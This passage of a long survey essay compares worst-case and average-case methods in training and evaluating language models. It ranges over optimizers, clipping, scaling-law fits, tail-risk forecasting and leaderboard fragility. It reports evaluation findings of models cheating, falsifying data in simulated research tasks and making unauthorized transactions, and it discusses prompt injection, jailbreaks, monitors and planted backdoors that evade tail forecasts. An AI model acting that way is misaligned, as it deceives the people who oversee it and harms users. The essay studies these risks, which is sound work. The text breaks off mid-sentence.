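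The steps also cause problems late in training. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, explain that Muon's updates do not shrink as the gradient does, so it makes fast early progress but overshoots near a solution. They cite a proof that on some convex functions Muon fails to converge under any learning-rate schedule. In their small language-model experiments, switching from Muon to AdamW kept the early speed and improved the final stage.

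### Which optimizers the reports name

Shen and colleagues nevertheless list several large models that have moved to Muon, including Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement that applies Muon separately to each attention head, and reports that it also worked better than plain Muon for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. But *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, uses AdamW for all of them.

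| Model | Year | Most weight matrices | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Adam | Adam |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | AdamW | AdamW |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | AdamW | AdamW |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Muon | AdamW |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | Muon, partly by attention head | AdamW; balanced momentum for embeddings |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | AdamW | AdamW |

The 2026 models in the table are all open, so they are weak evidence about the optimizers behind closed frontier models.

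Developers give practical reasons for these choices, none of which involves a regret bound. DeepSeek's report credits Muon with faster convergence and more stable training. In V4.1-Flash, the developers replaced Adam for the large embedding tables to save memory. Their new update rescales the momentum so that its rows and columns have roughly equal typical sizes, and it worked better than Adam in their tests. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on open Portuguese models, adopted Muon for the main matrices after a pilot on 25 billion tokens. The volatility of the gradient norm was 0.077 with Muon and AdamW together and 0.191 with AdamW alone.

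K2-Horizon's recipe also uses weight decay and checkpoint averaging, which are both related to worst-case methods. In logistic regression, weight decay solves a DRO problem, and its strength corresponds to the radius of a Wasserstein ball. The K2-Horizon team instead set the strength by how quickly AdamW should discount earlier parameter values, which for the 32-billion-parameter model is over about a tenth of the run. The team also averaged the parameters from the last few checkpoints. For the largest model, it averaged four checkpoints, 1,500 steps apart, as a substitute for lowering the learning rate. Online-to-batch conversion averages parameters too, but its theorem requires a convex loss and an average over the whole run.

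### Gradient clipping

Many recipes limit the size of each gradient. If $g$ is the average gradient over a batch and $c$ the threshold, clipping replaces $g$ with

$$g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right).$$

GPT-3, Llama 2 and every K2-Horizon model used a threshold of 1. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) used the same threshold with both Muon and AdamW, for models with up to 600 million parameters.

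With one parameter, the clipped gradient is $\max(-c, \min(c, g))$, which is Huber's score function. If a statistician estimates the centre of some readings by gradient descent on squared error, using one reading at a time, clipping each gradient makes this gradient descent on the Huber loss.

The resemblance is much weaker for large models, because developers clip the average gradient over a batch, not each example's gradient. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on batches of 4,096 sequences. Suppose 4,095 of them have gradients of length 0.5 in a useful direction, and one corrupt sequence has a gradient of length 40,960 at right angles to it. The average has a useful part of 0.5 and a harmful part of 10. Clipping the average to length 1 scales these to 0.05 and 0.999, so the corrupt sequence still determines the direction almost entirely. Clipping each sequence's gradient to length 1 before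 averaging would leave the useful part at 0.5 and reduce the harmful part to 0.0002.

The threshold is also arbitrary by Huber's standards. Huber derived $k$ from the share of contaminated data and the scale of the errors, whereas the K2-Horizon team used the same threshold for models that differ in size by a factor of 400.

Clipping a batch's gradient limits its effect on later steps. Adam already bounds the influence of one enormous gradient, since $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ grow together. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, such a gradient moves a parameter by at most 0.45 times the learning rate on the first step, and by about 5.8 times the learning rate in total before its effect on the momentum fades. But it also inflates $v_t$, so ordinary gradients produce very small updates for some time afterward. After a gradient 1,000 times the usual size, $\sqrt{v_t}$ takes about 200 steps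 to return close to normal. Clipping largely prevents this. Adam's updates would hardly change if every gradient were twice as large, so under Adam clipping matters mainly when some batches have much larger gradients than others.

In *Musec*, Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) apply Huber's function to Muon. Muon sets every singular value to 1, which resembles the score function of the median in ignoring how far away a reading lies. They argue that this flattening causes spikes in the loss and unbounded growth of the weights. Their method clips only the singular values above a threshold. With a threshold of 1, singular values of 5, 0.5 and 0.01 become 1, 0.5 and 0.01, whereas Muon would set all three to 1. A soft version stayed stable at settings where existing variants of Muon diverged, and matched them when they were well tuned. The method still acts on momentum from whole batches, so it cannot single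 out a corrupt example.

### The Huber loss in scaling laws

Huber's loss itself appears in the statistics that developers use to plan large runs. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors trained over 400 language models and fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

to their final losses, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The result is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after the model that they then trained. They fitted it by minimizing the Huber loss of the difference between the predicted and actual $\log L$, with a threshold of $\delta = 0.001$.

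This threshold is very low, corresponding to an error of 0.1% in the loss. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) cites differences of up to 3.5% between runs that differ only in their random seed. If errors are typically about 1%, the threshold is a tenth of their size, whereas the threshold for Huber's estimator at 5% contamination is 1.4 times their size. The fit is then close to minimizing the absolute error, as the median does.

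Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They recovered 245 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure, then minimized the same Huber loss. Their curve fitted the points much better than the published one:

| | Hoffmann and co-authors | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
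| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The replication agrees with Hoffmann and co-authors' two other methods and with the ratio they used for Chinchilla. The original confidence interval for one key exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The error came from the optimization. Hoffmann and co-authors had averaged the Huber loss over the data points instead of summing it, and the optimizer stopped too early because the values were so small. With a threshold of 0.001, an error of 1% contributes only about 0.00001 to the loss. Rounding the published parameters made the fit even worse, and a robust loss could not prevent either mistake.

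Besiroglu and colleagues also left out five outliers, although the Huber loss limits their influence. These models had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. The measurements may be accurate, since the formula seems to fail at such extreme ratios. Including the five models did not change the main conclusions.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, report that the Huber loss with this threshold is still the most common choice for fitting scaling laws. For four sets of real training runs, they looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. They then extrapolated the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

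Part of this range comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits had a Huber loss 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimization does not always remove it. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore developed a search that is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal fit and that bounds the predictions of all curves that fit almost as well.

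The choice of a robust loss may matter less than these problems. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 models using ordinary squared error, and found the same trends when they repeated the analysis with the Huber loss. Even their better predictions were typically off by about 4%, close to the variation between random seeds.

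## How frontier models are scored

A developer who trains a model on average loss can still judge it by its worst behaviour, but in late 2026 most scores that developers and outside evaluators publish are also averages. The main exceptions are some scores for resistance to attacks, in which a model counts as safe only if it withstands all of a fixed number of attempts.

### Which statistic evaluators report

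Developers usually release a frontier model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Astra resisted these attacks 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model that should refuse, OpenAI gives an attacker $n$ attempts and counts Astra as successful only if all $n$ fail. The security startup Gray Swan, which also tested Astra against prompt injection, estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds and averaged it over the harmful behaviours that the attackers wanted.

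Unless stated otherwise, Anthropic's coding scores for Claude Fable 5 are means of five trials at the highest reasoning effort, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card. This setting favours the model, whose score on one coding test rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at the highest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists single achievements, such as a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which show that a model can do a task but not how often it succeeds.

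Medians are less common. Artificial Analysis' page for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* leads with a single index score of 65, next to a median of 40 for comparable models. That median is taken across models, not across runs of one model.

Evaluators usually report cheating as a share of runs. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a monitor that checks whether a model cheated at any point in a run. A single bad action therefore marks the whole run, so longer runs give a model more chances to fail. AISI treats its results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cheating.

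| Evaluator and model | Headline figure | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% of prompt injections resisted | Mean over queries |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks resisted in $n$ attempts | Worst of $n$ |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% attack success in 15 attempts | Attacker's best of 15, averaged over behaviours |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra | Cheating in 0.8% of runs | Mean over runs |
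| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Coding scores | Mean of five trials at highest effort |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 | Best case |
| Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 | Index score of 65 | Composite score |

Some reports include the data for a worst-group comparison but don't use it as the headline. OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplaces and published the rate of misaligned outcomes overall and by category. When the models had no policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower overall rate than GPT-5.6 Luna, 18.8% against 19.7%. Unauthorized transactions were the worst category for both models, and Sol's rate there was higher, 38.0% against 33.5%. A developer choosing by the worst category would therefore pick Luna, even though Sol has the better overall rate.

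### Success every time and success at least once

If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the chance that all $k$ succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

A success rate of 99% sounds nearly perfect, but the chance of 100 successes in a row is only about 37%.

| Success rate per run | At least once in 10 runs | Every time in 10 runs | Every time in 100 runs |
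|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Pass@k suits tasks where a user can check the answers and keep a good one, such as writing a proof that a computer can verify. Panaganti and colleagues used it with $k = 8$ for their maths models. Pass^k suits tasks where a user cannot discard a bad run, such as handling payments every day. For a model under attack, the two measures give the same information, because the model resists all $k$ attempts exactly when the attacker never succeeds.

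A small change in a high average success rate can produce a large change in pass^k. OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injection rose by less than four percentage points, from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attacks succeed independently, the chance of withstanding 100 of them (pass^100) rises from 2% to 81%.

The mean alone does not determine pass^k when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose model A succeeds at each of 100 tasks 99% of the time, while model B always succeeds at 99 of them and always fails at the last. Both have a mean of 99%. If a user repeats one task 100 times, the average chance that all 100 attempts succeed (pass^100) is 37% with A and 99% with B. B is therefore better for most users, though it can't help those who need the last task.

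Gray Swan's result is ambiguous in the same way. A success rate of 8.5% in 15 attempts could mean that every attempt has a 0.6% chance of working, or that 8.5% of the behaviours are always open to attack and the rest never are. More attempts would help the attacker only in the first case. Gray Swan's chart also gives the rates for one and ten attempts, so readers can tell which case applies.

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator needs at least $k$ runs of each task. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the unbiased estimate is

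$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Nine successes in ten runs give an estimate of 50% for $k = 5$. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 59%, which is too high on average. Five trials per task, as in Anthropic's coding scores, are enough for a stable mean over many tasks but give little information about reliability on any one of them. A model with a true success rate of 55% on a task succeeds in all five trials 5% of the time.

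### Forecasting rare failures

Rare failures may not appear in an evaluation. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo had used only 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of them. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, there would have been an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no case in the most severe category. With zero cases in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 at the 95% confidence level, or about 55 cases in a million similar tasks.

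Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the sample with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a data set. Instead of recording whether one answer was bad, they estimate each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample some hundreds of prompts and estimate $p$ for each.
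2. Convert each probability to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to find the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, for an $n$ much larger than the sample.

If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability at that level, the straight line implies a power law,

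$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c},$$

with $c = -1/a$ and $C = e^{b/a}$. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrank by a third, so it should shrink by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

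A bad behaviour can also be likely overall even when no single prompt is likely to elicit it. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this total risk as well.

The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, it forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

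The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A fit to ten points depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator happened to sample.

In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would elicit the behaviour in more than half of the model's answers.

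### Later methods

Estimating a tiny elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many answers. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, 500 samples will contain none 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the cost by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To make this version, the evaluator changes the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common. A weight then corrects for the change:

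$$\Pr_\pi(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is harmful}\}\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the original model and $q$ the unsafe one. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful and their average weight is 1/5,000, the estimate is 0.0001. The paper reports that 500 samples suffice for probabilities of this size.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search over prompts instead, and need only the model's answers. They keep the most extreme prompts from a sample, generate similar ones that are at least as extreme, and repeat. To estimate the probability of the behaviour, they multiply the shares kept at each stage by the share of the last set that shows it. If three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of the last set shows the behaviour, the estimate is $0.1^3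 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, built by converting random numbers into tokens using another language model. Changing that helper model changes the estimated probabilities, so the researchers present them as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as forecasts of how often users will see the behaviour.

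In another line of work, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning agents so that their tail risk is easier to forecast.

### A tail is not a worst case

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, that the tail of the score distribution has a Gumbel shape, and that the ten highest scores lie in that tail. Their experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular model may receive billions of requests a day.

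A backdoor would break the second assumption. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, and the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary prompts. The fitted line could be perfect for those prompts and still fail to predict the failure, which an attacker who knows the trigger can cause in one attempt.

A minimax bound would hold for every prompt in a stated set, however rare. The forecast $Q(n)$ describes the worst of $n$ random draws, so it rises with $n$ and depends on how often users write each prompt. The two coincide only if $n$ is large enough for the draws to include the worst prompt.

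DRO offers a middle ground between average-case and worst-case scoring. If a behaviour occurs in one request in a million under the evaluation distribution, and no kind of request becomes more than 100 times as common in deployment, the behaviour can occur in at most one request in 10,000. The limit of 100 is the cap on reweighting that defines CVaR, applied here to an estimate of the tail. An attacker who keeps repeating one successful prompt can exceed that cap.

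Evaluators can also search for failures directly, as OpenAI does with automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find prompts too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss failures because it tries the wrong kinds of attack. The worst failure found is therefore only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is. OpenAI's "worst-case" rate for jailbreaks is the worst result against the particular attackers and budget used in the test.

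### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Worst-case analysis can also test the scores themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users submit a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that an analyst would have to drop only two of the 57,477 votes in a historical data set, or 0.003%, to change the leader from one preview version of GPT-4 to another.

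There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes, and far more ways to choose ten. Huang and colleagues use influence functions, rather than testing every combination, to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores. They start with the models whose scores are closest, remove the votes that contribute most to the gap, and fit the scores again. Because this refit is exact, removing the votes they identify does change the leader in every case they report, even though the influence estimates are approximate. The search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

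Both influential votes were surprising losses by the second-placed model, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on the scores is proportional to the difference between the result and its predicted probability. If a model loses to one it should beat 90% of the time, the pull is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. The pull can't exceed 1, so one bad vote can't move the scores arbitrarily far. The scores hardly moved, but they were close enough for the order to change.

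| Data set | Judges | Votes | Dropped to change the leader | Leader unchanged after random 1% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 77% of trials |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 100% |
| Search Arena | Users | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 100% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) | 100% |
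| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 100% |

MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, whereas the other sites rely on whatever users ask. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and a short list is less likely to have two nearly equal models at the top. We can't tell these explanations apart from the data, and better questions may also widen the gaps between models.

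An obvious objection to the study is that models with nearly tied scores should be expected to swap ranks. Huang and colleagues found that rankings are more sensitive when scores are closer. On Chatbot Arena, the leader also changed in 23% of trials when they deleted 1% of the votes at random, so there was never enough data to tell which of the two versions was better.

The small percentage of votes needed to reverse a ranking can also overstate how fragile the ranking is. If two equally good models receive 10,000 votes between them, chance alone typically gives one of them a lead of about 100. A lead of 200 would be statistically significant, yet dropping 201 of the winner's votes, or 2% of the total, would reverse it. With a million votes, a lead of 2,000 is significant, and dropping 0.2% reverses it. The share needed to overturn a barely significant result shrinks as the number of votes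 grows. Basketball rankings are similarly sensitive, and dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

Chatbot Arena's operators already allow for near-ties with a second ranking, in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Huang and colleagues found that this ranking was more stable but still sensitive. Changing the group in first place took 29 votes on Chatbot Arena and 160 on Webdev Arena. On Search Arena it took 25, fewer than the 61 needed to change the leader by score. Near-ties can explain this sensitivity too, because a model whose interval barely overlaps the leader's can leave the group after a tiny change. Shared places avoid ranking one of two equal models above the other, but they still need a cut-off, and some model may always lie close to it.

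## Explanations for the limited influence

Developers of frontier models still train on averages and mostly report averages, for at least five possible reasons. Several could be true at once, so the most useful evidence fits one explanation better than the others.

### Too much pessimism

The simplest explanation is that guarding against unlikely cases lowers average performance too much. Worst-case analysis has misled computer scientists in this way before. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of the simplex method, which Dantzig proposed in the 1940s for optimizing a linear function under linear constraints. It routinely solves problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially. The ellipsoid method was the first algorithm for the task with a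 polynomial worst-case running time, so it is better by that standard, but it can't compete with the simplex method in practice.

Sometimes every option has the same worst case. For example, a computer whose fast memory is full has to evict a page of data whenever a program requests a page that isn't there. Against any deterministic eviction rule, an opponent can keep requesting the page it just evicted, so every request misses and all such rules look equally bad. In practice, evicting the least recently used page usually works better than evicting the page that has been there longest, because programs tend to return to pages they used recently.

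Worst-case analysis implicitly assumes what Roughgarden calls a "Murphy's Law" model of data, and the remedy is to restrict the opponent. Albers and co-authors (2005) do this by allowing any $n$ consecutive requests to involve at most $f(n)$ different pages. If $f(n)$ is $\sqrt{n}$, rounded up, and the memory holds 100 pages, evicting the least recently used page leads to misses on at most about 1% of requests in a long sequence. This is still a worst-case guarantee, and the restriction serves the same purpose as an ambiguity set. Relying on an average instead is risky because a designer can "overfit" an algorithm to one assumed distribution of inputs, as Roughgarden (2020) warns in *Distributional Analysis*.

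Some of the experiments with language models fit this explanation. Plain DRO came last of the nine methods that Wang and colleagues tested for RLHF, and group DRO on raw loss would concentrate pretraining on the noisiest text. But measuring regret or excess loss removes much of this pessimism, and Savage described the regret rule decades ago. DoReMi showed in 2023 that using excess loss can even improve average performance, yet Olmix still minimizes an average. Protection can also sacrifice little accuracy. Huber's estimator for 5% contamination has only 5% more variance than the mean on clean data.

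Roughgarden makes an exception for security, where someone may choose the input after studying the algorithm. People who plant documents in a training corpus or write jailbreaks do this, so the pessimism of worst-case analysis is a poor reason to ignore these attacks.

### Unknown ambiguity sets

Słowik and Bottou argue that DRO "merely displaces" the difficulty into the choice of the ambiguity set and the calibration constants. Suppose a developer wants an image classifier that no invisible change to a picture can fool. The right ambiguity set would contain every change that people can't see, but nobody has a formula for it, so developers usually limit how much each pixel may change. A tight limit excludes many invisible changes, such as shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel, while a loose one allows noise that anyone would notice. Training against that noise may make the model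 less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Named groups are easier to handle because a developer can list them, though the list may be incomplete. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend deploying the system experimentally, looking for missed groups among the examples where it is least accurate, and starting again with the longer list. An image can be changed in far too many ways for this approach to work. Even with a complete list, people may disagree about what accuracy is acceptable for each group.

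If this explanation is right, worst-case methods should help most where the uncertainty set is easy to write down. The classifier experiments roughly fit this prediction. Group DRO beat well-tuned ERM on MultiNLI and CivilComments, where the test groups were known, but not on DomainBed, where the test domain was missing from training. However, balancing the groups worked slightly better than group DRO on CivilComments, so knowing the groups accounted for much of the benefit there. The set is hardest to write down for backdoors, because a developer who knew the trigger well enough to include it would already have found the attack.

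Training on the average also involves choosing a set, because ERM is DRO with a single distribution in the set, and that distribution is almost certainly not the one the model will face. Olmix already had a list of tasks and could have minimized the largest predicted error among them, so uncertainty about the set can't explain why it didn't.

### Scale and broader data

Another possible explanation is that larger models and broader data improved performance on weak groups anyway. Developers wanted both for other reasons, so these improvements required no additional work, whereas a new objective needs tuning and may lower average performance.

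A large model can also make the DRO objective irrelevant. If the model fits nearly every training example, DRO has almost no loss left to reduce unless the developer regularizes the model. Słowik and Bottou suggest viewing regularization as data augmentation, which replaces each example with many similar ones. The groups' losses are then no longer zero, so reweighting matters again, but DRO and ordinary rebalancing become practically equivalent. This argument doesn't cover pretraining, where the loss stays well above zero.

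A direct test would train models of several sizes on narrow and broad data, with and without a worst-case objective, and compare how much each change helps the worst group per unit of compute. Existing experiments cover only parts of this test. On The Pile, training on web text alone achieved most of DoReMi's gain over the manual weights. GRAPE's lead over a similar method with equal task weights shrank as the models grew, as the explanation implies, but the gain that Panaganti and colleagues got from reweighting prompts did not shrink with model size. All these results are averages over benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about weak groups.

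A model can also improve on average while getting worse in some cases, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's simulated workplaces. Scale does not protect against an attacker either. Souly and colleagues found that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to backdoor models of every size they tested.

### Rewards for average scores

Researchers may also neglect worst-case methods because they get no credit for good worst-case performance. Roughgarden observes that once a field has a measure of performance, most computer scientists start looking for algorithms that improve it. Worst-case running time has motivated such work for over half a century, leading to thousands of new algorithms, many of them useful. Machine learning mostly uses average benchmark scores, so researchers probably work on improving those instead.

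Even research on worst-case objectives is often evaluated by average performance. Panaganti and colleagues trained with a form of group DRO but mainly reported average accuracy, and the most critical test of DoReMi used average perplexity. After Sagawa and colleagues published worst-group results on Waterbirds and CelebA, other researchers started to compete on that measure, but much of the apparent gain disappeared once Idrissi and colleagues tuned the baseline properly. Incentives can explain how much effort researchers put into a method, but not why it fails to outperform alternatives in a fair comparison.

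Causation could also run the other way. Evaluators may report averages because most users care mainly about typical requests. They do publish worst-of-$n$ scores for jailbreaks, where a single success can do serious harm. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because telling the two accounts apart would require a case in which the rewards changed while users' needs stayed the same.

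### Tools without guarantees

The remaining explanation is that the theory had more influence than it seems, because developers adopted its tools without its guarantees. Something similar happened within statistics.

*John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) describes a 1960 paper in which Tukey mixed a normal distribution with a second one three times as wide. Tukey asked whether to measure spread by the standard deviation or the mean absolute deviation. On data from the first distribution alone, the mean deviation is 88% as efficient, so the standard deviation of 88 readings is as accurate as the mean deviation of 100. If just two readings in a thousand come from the wider distribution, the mean deviation is slightly better, and at 5% it is about twice as efficient.

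The new methods did less well on real data. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, tested them on historical measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, whose values are now known far more precisely. Light trimming, which drops a few of the most extreme readings, did somewhat better than the sample mean, but the mean compared favourably with many of the more recent proposals. One difficulty with such data is that a faulty instrument can shift all the readings in the same direction, and no robust estimator can correct a shared error.

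Robust statistics spread nonetheless. By 2003, according to Kafadar, robust methods and attention to departures from assumptions were routine in much of the statistics literature, and many schools taught children to draw Tukey's boxplots. Kafadar was writing in a tribute to Tukey, however, and the literature may not reflect what most people do with data. Still, a boxplot provides no worst-case guarantee. Tukey liked Churchill Eisenhart's idea of "practical power", defined as a procedure's mathematical power multiplied by the probability that anyone will use it. Simple methods do well by this standard. For example, discarding examples until the groups are equal in size takes far less time than group DRO.

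The case that machine learning absorbed ideas from these theories is strongest for Adam, which grew out of AdaGrad but lost its regret guarantee, and for the Huber loss, which is used to fit scaling laws. Other tools, such as gradient clipping, may only resemble those ideas. Brekelmans and colleagues found a worst-case interpretation of the KL penalty in RLHF, but the penalty was already in use, so their result doesn't show that the theory inspired it.

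Absorption also does not explain why the tools spread and the objectives did not. Developers justify their optimizers by citing faster training, stability and lower memory use, all of which help average performance. They seem to have kept the parts of the theory that did little or no harm to ordinary performance.

### Choosing without probabilities

Even if all five explanations are partly true, developers may be wrong to neglect the worst case. One argument for considering it starts from choices where nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes.

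In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black justifies both choices, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3.

Both choices make sense to someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff over a set of distributions, a rule called maxmin expected utility. If the set contains every possible share of black balls from 0 to 2/3 and a winning bet pays 90 euros, the lowest expected payoffs are 30 euros for red against 0 for black, and 60 euros for "black or yellow" against 30 for "red or yellow".

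Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. The characteristic axiom is that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either one. A bet on black alone or yellow alone has a worst-case value of 0. Half a bet on each is worth 30 euros whatever the proportions, because the two colours always total 60 balls. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) argues against the view, common among economists, that a rational person must assign probabilities to everything.

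*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) applies the same idea to AI policy. There is little empirical evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so Lohn recommends that policymakers also use tools that don't require a probability. The axioms are less useful to a developer because they imply that a suitable set of distributions exists but don't determine what it contains.

### Infra-Bayesianism

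Bayesian learning has a similar problem, because its strongest guarantees assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. This assumption can't hold if the environment contains the learner or other learners at least as complex. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a framework for these situations called infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021).

Each hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a closed convex set of distributions, so it can be a partial description of the world. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) gives the example of a hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0. The learner can rely on those bits and assumes the worst about the rest. It would be paralysed if it guarded against every imaginable disaster, but it can hold a prior over many hypotheses, one of which may limit how likely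 a disaster is, so it assumes the worst only where its hypotheses leave the outcome open.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, combine this idea with regret bounds. An opponent first picks a true hypothesis $h^*$ from a known class. In each round, the learner chooses an option $x_t$, known as an arm, and the opponent chooses any distribution from the set $h^*(x_t)$. The learner then sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and receives the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$. The regret is

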